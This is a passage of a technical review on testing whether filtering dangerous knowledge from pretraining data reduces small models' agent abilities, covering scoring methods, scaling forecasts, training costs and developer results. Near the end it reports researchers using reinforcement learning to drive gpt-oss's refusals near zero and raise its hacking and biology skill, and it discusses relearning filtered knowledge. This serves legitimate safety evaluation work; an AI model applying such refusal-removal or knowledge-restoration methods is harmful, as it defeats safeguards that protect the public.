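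The objection also applies to estimating whole-task success by multiplying the step scores. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that both methods from Phuong and colleagues make estimates less variable but also introduce bias. The estimate can be too high because a prepared state is tidier than one the agent would have left behind. It can also be too low, as an example adapted from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues shows. Suppose an agent understands one task in ten, and passes both steps of those tasks but fails both steps of the others. It scores 10% on each step, so multiplying gives 1%, but it completes 10% of the tasks.

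Comparing two models on the same steps removes only the part of this bias that affects both equally. Researchers can check for the rest by starting some runs one step earlier. If the baseline model passes steps 2 and 3 half the time each, and joining them adds no difficulty, it should complete both in about 25% of runs that start at step 2. If it completes both in only 10%, joining the steps is hard for it, and researchers should check whether the filtered model falls further below its own expected rate. They can also give the agent the prepared state and the overall goal without naming the next step, which leaves more of the choice to the agent. These checks require extra runs, but without them the result supports a claim about step 3 and is weak evidence about the ability to finish the task.

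### A simpler scaffold

Researchers can instead keep the task as it is and help the model act. METR (2024) recommends that a tested agent reliably follow instructions, use its tools in the right format and make a reasonable attempt at the goal.

In *EFFGEN*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. It shortens prompts by 57% on average, mostly with simple rules that replace wordy phrases, split long sentences, delete repeated instructions and turn the rest into bullet points. They tested it on 13 benchmarks of tool use, reasoning and memory. The prompt changes helped the smallest models most, improving results by 11.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model compared with 2.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

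EffGen also estimates how complex a request is and splits complicated ones into subtasks. This improved the small model's results by 3.6% and the large model's by 7.9%. Splitting should be turned off in a test of planning, since the scaffold would do some of the planning. It would be less of a problem in a test of whether the model has the knowledge each step needs.

METR also advises evaluators to use whichever version of the scaffold gets the highest score. That makes sense for measuring how dangerous one model is, but it can bias a filtering experiment. If researchers try ten scaffolds on the baseline model, keep the best and then test the filtered model with it, the baseline has an advantage unrelated to the filter. They should choose the scaffold by testing both models on harmless tasks.

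Small details of the prompt can matter too. Gumaan at first included an example dialogue with speaker labels, and the models copied the label "you:" into their replies, which the parser rejected. This happened more often with some versions of the scaffold than with others, which distorted the comparison, so Gumaan had to repeat the runs.

### Training on harmless agent tasks

A base model that has never used tools may need training in how to act. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models on about 21,000 examples of tool use. Some were office tasks such as scheduling meetings and answering email, and the rest came from public collections. The training changed only a small set of added parameters and took about ten hours on one processor. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 53% to 99% on the kinds of office task it had trained on, from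 52% to 81% on a harder set with unfamiliar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never used.

Three weaker models, with 1.7 to 3.8 billion parameters, rose from 4–25% to 69–99% on the office tasks. On tasks unlike those in training, they gained 26 to 55 points. So cheap, harmless training can raise a small commercial model's scores well above zero. But the tasks were short. An efficient solution took about two tool calls on average, far fewer than most terminal or coding work requires.

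AgentFounder worked on longer tasks, with up to 128 tool calls each. Su and colleagues trained versions with 1, 4 and 30 billion parameters, which averaged 20.4%, 32.7% and 48.9% on web research benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter version beat Kimi K2, a much larger general model, which averaged 29.6%. Even the smallest version scored high enough for a large effect from a data filter to be visible. But these are research tasks, so they would not show whether the same model could carry out a long cyber attack or run a server.

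The method would be hard to use in a filtering experiment because the extra pretraining text could restore the filtered knowledge. Before ordinary agent training, Su and colleagues continued pretraining on about 300 billion tokens, including web pages, search results and Wikipedia. That is more than half of the 550 billion tokens used to train each *Deep Ignorance* model. O'Brien and colleagues restored some of the filtered knowledge in those models with about 300 million tokens of carefully chosen papers. If just 0.1% of AgentFounder's extra text concerned the filtered subject, that would also be about 300 million tokens, though probably of lower quality.

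Researchers may be able to skip most of the extra pretraining. An ordinary Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 0.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Su and colleagues gave its base model only the later agent training, and it scored between 24.5% and 28.6%, depending on the examples they used. Adding the extra pretraining raised the score to between 31.4% and 39.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent training, which takes less compute, at least at this size. They published no such comparison for the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions.

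### Keeping the comparison fair

Any extra training has to give both models the same examples in the same order, for the same number of steps and with the same settings. Kovalenko and Redchych did this when they compared several ways of learning from mistakes. Every version started from the same trained model and was trained for 300 more steps, and one version, the control, continued ordinary training. None of the other methods did better than the control on tasks outside the training set. Without the control, Kovalenko and Redchych could have mistaken the effect of 300 more steps for the effect of a method.

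The training examples must also contain nothing on the filtered subject. If the filter removed text about hacking, this rules out the approach used for the specialised 4-billion-parameter hacking model, which did well on Cybench subtasks. Recordings of a stronger agent are a less obvious risk, since they include whatever that agent knew or looked up. The safest course is to run the original filter over all the new material, including tool outputs.

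Even then, researchers should test both models' knowledge of the filtered subject before and after the extra training. If the gap between the models shrinks, the training has probably restored some of the knowledge the filter removed. The cloze format, which hides the answer options, is best for these tests.

Training on public tool-use datasets can also push a model's score back towards zero. Some of these datasets contain stock refusals, such as a statement that the assistant has no suitable tool. After training on them, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on one part of a public tool-calling benchmark fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, even though it still completed 99% of the office tasks. Kovalenko and Redchych removed the refusals and limited the number of other examples without a tool call, which raised accuracy to 84.8%. Testing only on tasks like those in training would have missed the problem.

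The last safeguard is a harmless task that matches the dangerous one as closely as possible, used to measure how much of a fall in score comes from a general loss of skill, such as weaker command-line work. In the weather station example, the matching task might be repairing a tide gauge's feed, whose data format stayed in the training text. Suppose the baseline model passes step 3 50% of the time in both tasks, while the filtered model passes it 25% of the time for the weather station and 45% for the tide gauge. Then 5 points of the 25-point fall come from a general loss of skill, and the other 20 are specific to what the filter removed.

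Distinguishing a specific loss of the dangerous skill from a general loss of ability takes about 185 runs of each task per model, instead of 55 runs of one task, because all four scores vary by chance. The harmless task also has to be as long as the dangerous one. If the success rate at each step drops from 97% to 96%, the score falls by 10 points on a 20-step task but only about 4 on a 5-step task, so a short harmless task would make it look as if the filter had specifically reduced the dangerous skill. The baseline model also has to score similarly on both tasks, to avoid a floor effect on the harmless one.

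## Scoring probabilities instead of successes, and projecting across model sizes

Easier tasks and extra training are ways of getting a weak model to finish something. Researchers can also skip that and measure how close the model comes. They take a correct solution, written by a person or a stronger model, and record the probability that the tested model gives to each of its tokens, given the task and the tokens before it. The log-likelihood score is the sum of the logarithms:

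$$\log P(\text{solution}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \text{task}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the solution and $T$ is the number of tokens. The negative average log-probability per token is the loss, the same quantity that pretraining lowers.

Suppose a solution has 45 ordinary tokens and 5 specialised tokens from the filtered subject, such as the name of a data format. Both models give each ordinary token a probability of 0.8. The baseline model gives each specialised token 0.2, and the filtered model gives each one 0.05.

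| | Baseline model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood score | −18.1 | −25.0 |
| Loss per token | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Chance of writing exactly this solution | 1 in 72 million | 1 in 73 billion |

If this were the only correct solution, both models would score zero in any practical number of attempts, but their log-likelihood scores clearly differ. Detecting the difference also takes few tasks. If we assume that the gap in loss varies between solutions with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 37 solutions would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

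The total alone doesn't show what the filtered model lost. A model that gave every ordinary token a probability of 0.69 and every specialised token 0.19 would also score −25.0, but it would be a little worse at everything. Researchers should look at which tokens account for the gap, and also score both models on harmless solutions.

### Token-level filtering

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Only the largest models scored high enough on medical questions for a comparison, and only with suitable training data. Rathi and Radford chose an educational selection of web text because 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on the ordinary version did poorly on the medical tests. They also trained the models on 122,000 examples, mostly multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy on similar questions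 from 23% to 66%. Loss was a usable measure at every model size without either step.

Their main idea was to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. About 77% of the documents in their data contained at least one medical token, but only about half the tokens in the documents their document filter flagged were medical. A document filter therefore misses some medical text and throws away a lot of non-medical text. To label tokens, they trained a small classifier that reads the text in both directions, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computing depending on the words around it.

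They used the labels in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Token removal masks the loss too, but also replaces each medical token with a placeholder so the model never sees it.

A gap in loss is hard to interpret, so they converted it into computing power. They first plotted the baseline models' loss on medical articles against the compute used to train them, with both axes logarithmic. For each filtered model, they then read off how much compute a baseline model would need to reach the same loss:

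$$\text{compute slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute a baseline model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

(Their appendix prints this fraction upside down, which would give a number below one.) For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering.

Rathi and Radford trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count, and these slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. A 30-fold slowdown means the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. Their smallest baseline has 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to come from extrapolating below the model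 sizes they measured. The measured range supports a slowdown of at least roughly 900-fold.

Large slowdowns can also come from moderate gaps in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If ten times the compute lowered loss by 11%, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 19% higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss about 56% higher.

Loss masking acts directly on the quantity being measured, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on questions. With either document filtering or token filtering, the models scored near chance on Indian medical entrance-exam questions, so that test could not show the large difference that appeared in the loss. The difference did appear in free-form answers. A language model judged the token-filtered models' answers to be about ten times less correct than the baseline's (a caption in the same paper gives the figure as up to 20 times),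 while document filtering had a milder effect. This is decent evidence that loss on medical text tracks usable medical knowledge.

Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so researchers can't save much money by filtering only the later part. The slowdown grew with model size. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn from the few dangerous examples the filter misses or from examples they find with search tools.

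None of this measures what an agent can do. The slowdown describes how well a model predicts medical articles, and the classifier identifies tokens that carry medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford concede that some tokens might build a capability without seeming relevant to it. If a filter caused a 7,000-fold slowdown on text about computer attacks, an agent wouldn't necessarily need 7,000 times the compute to carry out an attack, because much of the attack would depend on ordinary programming skills that the filter hadn't affected.

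### Other methods measured by loss

Three related methods try to improve on filtering, and researchers judged all three mainly by loss.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking, a method that reserves a small part of a model's parameters for an unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject changes only those parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. The method is meant to cope with text that the labelling misses. In one test, the unwanted subject was Spanish, and 144 million Spanish tokens went unlabelled. The model learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

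*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, which adds a removable module for each unwanted subject, so that one training run can produce many versions of a model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) first filters out medical documents and then, every 50 training steps, takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

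| Study | Parameters | Unwanted subject | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | Compute slowdown | Over 7,000-fold for token removal, about 30-fold for document filtering |
| Shilov and colleagues | 8 to 64 million; 254 million | Spanish; biology | Loss, and tokens needed to relearn biology | 92 million tokens, the same as strict filtering |
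| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, a rare programming language | Share of baseline training that gives the same loss | 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering, when half the data had no labels |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Medicine | Tokens needed to relearn medicine | 2.09 million, against 0.10 million for filtering alone |

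The results can't be ranked against each other. A share of 0.60 equals only a 1.7-fold slowdown, but Roland and colleagues measured it over the training of a single baseline model, while Rathi and Radford compared separate models of different sizes. The relearning figures differ even more. Undoing ordinary filtering took 85 to 92 million tokens in one study and 0.10 million in the other. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training settings that restored the knowledge fastest, and they used a different subject and larger models. Token counts are therefore useful for comparing two models within a study, but they aren't a general measure of how durable filtering is.

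Glarou and Jaggi also found a case in which loss was a badly misleading measure of how much medical knowledge a model had lost. They tried two ways of running the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, on a model with 113 million parameters. One raised medical loss by 0.47 and the other by 10.99. Yet restoring the baseline's medical loss took almost the same amount of further training for both, 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as for filtering alone. Most of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps.

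A model can therefore give correct text a very low probability even when most of the knowledge is easy to recover. Shilov and colleagues guarded against this by slightly adjusting each model's output probabilities before measuring loss, and by checking that the increase in loss was spread over many tokens. Ordinary filtering is less likely to cause the problem because it doesn't actively push probabilities down. Researchers who rely on loss should still check whether giving the models the same brief further training closes most of the gap between them.

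All of these studies used loss partly because the models were small. Glarou and Jaggi scored the log-likelihood of correct answers on medical exams because small models' accuracy can stay near chance. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful results on WMDP. Roland and colleagues call loss a strong predictor of task performance but add that it "may not give a complete picture". Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same work for a general audience, notes that the tests did not involve real tasks and that Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models.

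The GRAM experiments also suggest that tests on small models underestimate a filter's effect, because the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. Roland and colleagues speculate that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which they can also learn from other text. Larger models would learn more that is specific to the subject, so filtering would remove more of what they learn. However, the group trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above.

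### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Predicting a filter's effect on larger models from small models' probabilities assumes that abilities grow gradually. Wei and colleagues (2022) argued that some abilities, which they called emergent, are absent from small models and appear only in large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the tasks. If only a perfect answer counts, steady improvement stays hidden until the model is nearly perfect. They proposed continuous measures instead, such as the number of tokens that would have to change to make an answer correct.

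This could happen on tasks with many steps. If the chance of success at each step rises steadily across three models, from 70% to 80% to 90%, the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 0.08% to 1.2% to 12%. Someone who sees only whole-task success would conclude that the ability had appeared between the last two models.

Later results support parts of both positions. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, followed a model with 1 billion parameters through training. Its accuracy on competition mathematics was very noisy and tended to fall, while its loss on correct solutions improved smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But when those solutions looked unlike ordinary pretraining text, the loss was at least as noisy as accuracy.

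Hu and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), found that small models improved consistently on tasks where ordinary scoring showed almost nothing. They also found abilities that grew at an accelerating rate with model size, which the usual scaling curve could not fit. Better measurement therefore removed some of the apparent suddenness, but not all of it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that another group reached a similar conclusion, that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable.

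Loss may also be an unreliable guide to ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which models with nearly identical loss had substantially different abilities, and another in which only a minority of the curves fitted to task performance reliably predicted how larger models would perform.

In a filtering experiment, the usefulness of log-likelihood scores depends mainly on whether the small baseline model already has a weak form of the ability. If it does, the scores may show that the filter reduced it. If the ability depends on something that only larger models learn, such as noticing that a plan has failed, the small models have nothing for the filter to remove. Filtered and unfiltered small models could then score the same, even if the filter would greatly delay the point at which a larger model acquires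 the ability.

### Predicting large models from small ones

Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, samples answers from the model until one passes and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts, rather than using probabilities of reference text. In principle it can measure arbitrarily low success rates, but the number of attempts needed rises quickly as the rate falls. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, detecting a filter that halves this rate would take about 470,000 attempts per model, by the formula for comparing two success rates. That may be feasible for short programs that a computer can check. If each attempt were a one-minute agent run, it would take nearly 11 months of running time per model.

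Scoring a reference solution takes far less compute because the model only has to read it once. Koh and colleagues' method, rBridge, uses a leading model's written reasoning as the reference and weights each token by how confident the leading model was when writing it. Tokens that matter to the solution tend to get higher weights than choices of layout or wording. The choice of weights can matter a great deal. In the example at the start of this section, equal weighting would give the 45 ordinary tokens nine times the total weight of the 5 that the filter affected.

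Patel and colleagues calculated ten measures for each token, such as its probability and whether it was the model's first choice. They averaged each measure across tokens using eight different weightings, which gave 80 averages. They then fitted combinations of these averages to some models' benchmark scores and tested the combinations on benchmarks they had left out of the fitting. They compared model rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

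| Method | Models measured | What it predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 3.7 to 98 million parameters | Which of two training datasets gives the better 1.2-billion-parameter model | Right for 80.8% of pairs |
| Koh and colleagues | 1 billion | Scores of 13- and 32-billion-parameter models on six benchmarks | Average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points |
| Patel and colleagues | 18 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | The same models' ranking on benchmarks left out of the fitting | Rank correlation of 0.81 |
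| Patel and colleagues | Early versions of a model in training | Its accuracy after up to 18 times the compute | About half the error of existing methods |

Ordinary loss on web text was much worse at ranking the 18 models, with a rank correlation of 0.36, and rBridge's was 0.33. rBridge probably did poorly because the models came from six families with different kinds of post-training. A baseline model and a filtered model have the same design and amount of training, so comparing them is closer to the conditions under which Koh and colleagues got good results.

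Still, 80.8% accuracy means the method put about 58 of the 300 pairs among the 25 datasets in the wrong order, and guessing would get 50% right. Most of the mistakes were presumably between datasets of similar quality. A baseline dataset and a filtered one may be more alike than most of the 300 pairs, since a filter often removes less than a tenth of the text. Koh and colleagues also left the harder benchmarks out of the ranking test because scores on them were too noisy even at 1.2 billion parameters. They used questions on school science and common sense instead.

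Patel and colleagues' combinations can't be fitted on a task where every available small model scores zero, because fitting requires models with different real scores. The best single measure they could choose without seeing the left-out benchmarks reached a rank correlation of only 0.54. This measure was usually the share of the expert's tokens that the model ranked as most likely, with extra weight for rare tokens. In a filtering experiment, many of the rare tokens would be vocabulary from the filtered subject, so the score could fall sharply because the model had lost some words, even if it had lost little skill.

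With 80 measures available, researchers could also easily find one that makes a filter look effective. They should choose the measure and weights before they compare the two models.

### From likelihood to an agent's success

Koh et al. and Patel et al. predicted scores on mathematics, exam questions and short programs. To apply the idea to agents, researchers would record an expert completing the whole task and measure the probability a model gives to the expert's commands. This assumes that a model that gives those commands a higher probability would also do better on its own.

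That assumption is weakest for errors. During scoring, the model gets the expert's earlier commands at every step, even where its own would have been wrong. Two agents that each choose the expert's command 90% of the time on a 20-step task would therefore get the same score. But if one notices and repairs 80% of its wrong commands and the other repairs only 10%, the first completes the task 67% of the time and the second 15%. METR's transcripts suggest that such differences are common in weak models, which often repeat a command that has already failed.

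Expert recordings also show only one way of doing the task. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two commands that work equally well, it will always pass that step, but its log-likelihood score will be 0.69 lower than that of a model that gives the expert's command a probability of 1. A filter that shifted probability from the expert's command to the other one could therefore lower the score without making the agent any worse.

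The score can also overstate a model's ability. Much of a recording consists of tool output and repeated file names, which a model can predict by copying from earlier in the recording. The expert's first few steps may also make the rest of the plan fairly obvious, so a model could score well on the later commands without being able to come up with the plan itself.

Scoring a filtered model on a recording without any searches could also greatly exaggerate the filter's effect on an agent with search. The model may give a low probability to a fact that it would look up before acting if it were running as an agent. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did nearly as well as the baseline once they had the relevant passage.

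Researchers can reduce most of these problems by scoring decisions instead of whole recordings. They stop the recording just before each important command and compare the probabilities of several possible continuations, much as Gumaan did to measure repetition. For one correct command and one plausible wrong one, the score is

$$\log p(\text{correct command}) - \log p(\text{wrong command})$$

Researchers can turn a long task into a series of questions by comparing the probabilities that a base model gives to a correct and an incorrect command at each step. The model can answer these questions without tools. If several commands are correct, researchers can add up their probabilities. The correct and incorrect commands should be similar in length and wording, or the score may mostly measure which style the model prefers.

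Some of the decisions should come just after a mistake. Researchers can take these from runs in which an agent went wrong and later recovered, and test whether the model gives the command that fixed the mistake a higher probability than a repeat of the one that failed. They can also prepare each decision with and without the search result an agent would need. If the filtered model does worse than the unfiltered one only when the result is missing, it has lost knowledge that search could replace. If it does worse in both versions, it may also have become worse at using the information. Because the researchers supply the search result, the test doesn't show whether the model would have searched or found the right page itself.

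Before relying on such a score, researchers should check it on models that complete some of the tasks, preferably several sizes of commercial base model from one family, since differences between families can distort the ranking. Each model would take the decision test and then attempt the tasks as an agent. If the decision scores and success rates rank the models differently, a gap between the baseline and filtered models on the decision test would be poor evidence about agents. If the rankings agree, the gap is stronger evidence, but the check covers only differences in size and training. A filter might lower a model's decision scores in some other way, such as by removing vocabulary, that matters less to an agent's success.

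## Moving the test to a larger model

If the baseline model never finishes a long task, even with hints, a suitable scaffold and agent training, researchers can't show that a filtered agent would finish fewer. They can still show that a filter damaged part of an ability by scoring separate decisions or supplying the early steps of a task. To show a drop in finished tasks, they need a baseline model that sometimes finishes them, which usually means a more expensive model.

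Adding parameters may not be enough, since larger models did no better than smaller ones in some of the Cybench and replication results. Before training anything, researchers should run published models of several sizes on the task and find the cheapest kind of model that scores high enough to make a filter's effect detectable.

### What a training run costs

By the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, each of the 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* models took about $2.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs to train.

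To convert this compute to dollars, suppose researchers rent H100s, a common Nvidia processor, for $2 an hour. An H100 can perform at most about $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second in the number format usually used for training. If it achieves 40% of that, it performs about $1.44\times10^{18}$ FLOPs in an hour.

The table applies these assumptions to four models. Rathi and Radford trained the smallest on about 20 tokens per parameter. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens. *JT-Safe* (2025) describes a 35-billion-parameter model whose first training stage used 4.5 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that all of this model's parameters are active for each token.

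| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOPs | H100-hours | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford's largest | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 270 | $540 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,800 | $32,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 600,000 | $1.2 million |
| *JT-Safe*, first stage | 35 billion | 4.5 trillion | 9.5 × 10²³ | 656,000 | $1.3 million |

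The estimates may be a little low. Tice and colleagues reported roughly 20,000 hours per run for models the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

Qwen3-4B has 42% fewer parameters than the *Deep Ignorance* models but took about 38 times as much computation to train, nearly as much as the first stage of the 35-billion-parameter model. Training computation is the main difference between the two kinds of small model. An academic group can easily work with a 4-billion-parameter model but can't afford to train one on 9,000 tokens per parameter.

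A matched pair costs twice as much as a single run. Training four baseline and four filtered models, to reduce noise from chance differences between runs, would cost about $10.5 million at the 35-billion-parameter size. Post-training, failed runs, staff and the filter would add to that. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used only 0.83% as many FLOPs as training one model, but the whole filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. That is 2,880 H100-hours, or 18% of the estimate for a training run, presumably because the H100s sat idle while the keyword check ran on CPUs.

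### Four ways to run the comparison

A full pair trained from scratch gives the clearest answer, but there are cheaper options.

| Option | Who can do it | If the agent's score falls | If it doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pair from scratch | Anyone who can pay for two runs | The filter reduced the ability in models of this kind | Any reduction is probably smaller than the test could detect |
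| New last phase on a published checkpoint | Outside groups, if the developer has released the data | Text from the last phase matters, so a full filter would probably do at least as much | Very little, because the model had already learned from earlier text |
| Removing knowledge from a finished model | Anyone with the weights | The knowledge may matter, or the removal may have damaged something else | The agent probably doesn't need that knowledge, if the removal worked |
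| A developer's own pair | The developer | The same as for a full pair, if the developer publishes enough to check | The same as for a full pair |

Comparing a capable agent trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data could also settle whether filtering makes an agent worse at searching for the knowledge it lacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that it may, because human experts search their own field better than other people do, but cites no direct test in large models.

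The same review warns that developers may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run. Testing saved versions during the run reduces this risk. *JT-Safe* describes software that automatically prepares each saved version for testing. A group training a pair of models could use something similar to see when each model starts to complete tasks.

### Changing only the last phase

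Many developers finish pretraining with a shorter phase of carefully selected text, called midtraining or annealing. An outside group can repeat this phase with different text if the developer has published the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before the phase began. The Allen Institute for AI publishes full training data and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models, according to *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that midtraining used 100 billion tokens and lists the share from each source, including 10% from one collection of code. Researchers can use these figures to estimate how much a filter would remove before they pay for training.

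At the prices assumed above, repeating that phase once would cost about $6,000 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and $27,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Producing both a filtered and an unfiltered version of the larger model would cost less than two of the *Deep Ignorance* runs. The researchers would still have to check that Olmo 3 can complete some of the tasks.

The restart should come just before the final cooldown, when developers often lower the learning rate to zero after holding it steady for most of training. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Starting from the finished model would mean raising it again, which could disturb what the model has learned. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes restarting from the checkpoint immediately before the cooldown and replacing the cooldown's text. The new phase took more steps than the original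 because the new documents did not fill each training sequence. In a filtering experiment, both models should have equally full sequences and the same number of steps.

Researchers must also repeat any later phases. *JT-Safe* extended its model's context to 32,768 tokens only in the third and last pretraining stage, and agents need long contexts to keep track of their work.

The main weakness of this option is that the model has already been trained on trillions of tokens of unfiltered text, and Rathi and Radford found filtering much less effective when it started late.

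Researchers can partly avoid the problem by reversing the experiment. They could find a harmless subject that hardly appears in the published training data, then add documents on it during the last phase of training for one of two models. The model without the documents would stand in for a filtered model. Comparing the two would test whether an agent needs the knowledge for a long task, although concentrated text at the end of training may teach a subject more effectively than the same text scattered through the run.

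Most published work on late phases concerns behaviour. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) added safety data to Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and found that much of the benefit survived later training on only general data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) compared starting safety training at different points in pretraining. Neither shows whether removing text late makes an agent less capable. However, the second paper tests each model straight after pretraining, again after standard post-training, and again after further training on harmless mathematics. A filtering experiment could use the same three tests to check whether a gap between filtered and unfiltered models survives the training that turns a base model into an agent.

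### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Researchers could instead take a capable open-weight model and try to suppress its knowledge of the subject. This takes far less compute than pretraining, and the model can already act as an agent.

Using circuit breaking as a substitute for filtering could make filtering look much more effective than it is. On knowledge tests, O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly less on cloze questions. But unlike filtering, circuit breaking also impaired the use of supplied passages, which an agent that searches depends on.

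This makes an unchanged score more informative than a lower one. If an agent still completes the task as often as before, even though it can neither recall the dangerous facts nor use them when it finds them, filtering those facts out of the pretraining data is unlikely to stop it. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers would have to confirm that the suppression works during long agent runs as well as on single questions. If the score falls, they can't tell how much of the drop is due to missing knowledge. *Open Technical Problems* also notes that the suppression methods that best withstand further training tend to harm a model's general knowledge and fluency. That harm could make an agent fail for unrelated reasons.

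### What developers say about their own filtering

Developers can run the full comparison most easily because they have the data, the processors and a post-training process that produces capable agents. Several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have said that they filter their data. O'Brien and colleagues listed such statements in 2025 and found that no developer gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result.

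Some filtering isn't aimed at dangerous capability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and says that filtering tailored to individual harms will come later.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the performance gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, but only for knowledge, and they didn't give the models' size. They also found that filtering too aggressively mainly harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. A developer whose customers include scientists therefore has a commercial reason to filter lightly, and the effect of a light filter may be too small to measure.

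A developer could publish a useful result without revealing its filter or its data. It would need to report both models' scores on the agentic tasks, the number of tasks and attempts, the share of text removed, and whether they had the same post-training. Outside evaluators could run the tests themselves if the developer gave them access to both models.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI has released two open-weight models that were pretrained on filtered data and score well above zero on ordinary agentic tasks. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one model with 117 billion parameters (5.1 billion active for each token) and one with 21 billion (3.6 billion active). At their highest reasoning setting, they solved 62.4% and 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, from the pretraining data.

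In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the larger model as dangerous as they could to estimate what a well-funded attacker might achieve with it. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, first to bring its refusals close to zero and then to improve its biology and hacking skills. The resulting model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level in both areas.

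Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests, to see whether filtering had an effect. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After the same training to reduce refusals, the two models performed about equally well on biology. The researchers concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

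This comparison is a weak test of filtering, although *Open Technical Problems* lists it among the cases where filtering was ineffective. The two models' training differed in more than the biology data, so another difference could have hidden an effect. The comparison also involves halving some datasets, and a model may learn most of a subject from the remaining half. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data also went through the GPT-4o filters. If it did, the comparison does not test those filters.

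They suggest that training gpt-oss on the removed documents might have made it more dangerous, but they didn't try it. That would have been a more direct test, and comparing gpt-oss with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data would have been better still. OpenAI reports neither test. It says that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours and the smaller one slightly more than a tenth as many. At $2 an hour, training an unfiltered version of the smaller model would cost somewhat more than $420,000 before post-training. Only OpenAI could do this, because it has not published the data.

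The cyber results show that a much larger model can still be on the floor. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which hardly improved its score on harder ones. They then tested it on five simulated networks, where every model, including o3, scored 0% without help. (They say that hints raised some scores above zero, while the model card says that no model solved any scenario even with hints.)

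Most of the observed failures had little to do with hacking. The agents misjudged how long commands would take, misused tools, gave up on promising approaches, and guessed answers too soon. Filtering out hacking text would not have caused these failures, so an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data would probably also have scored 0% on the networks.

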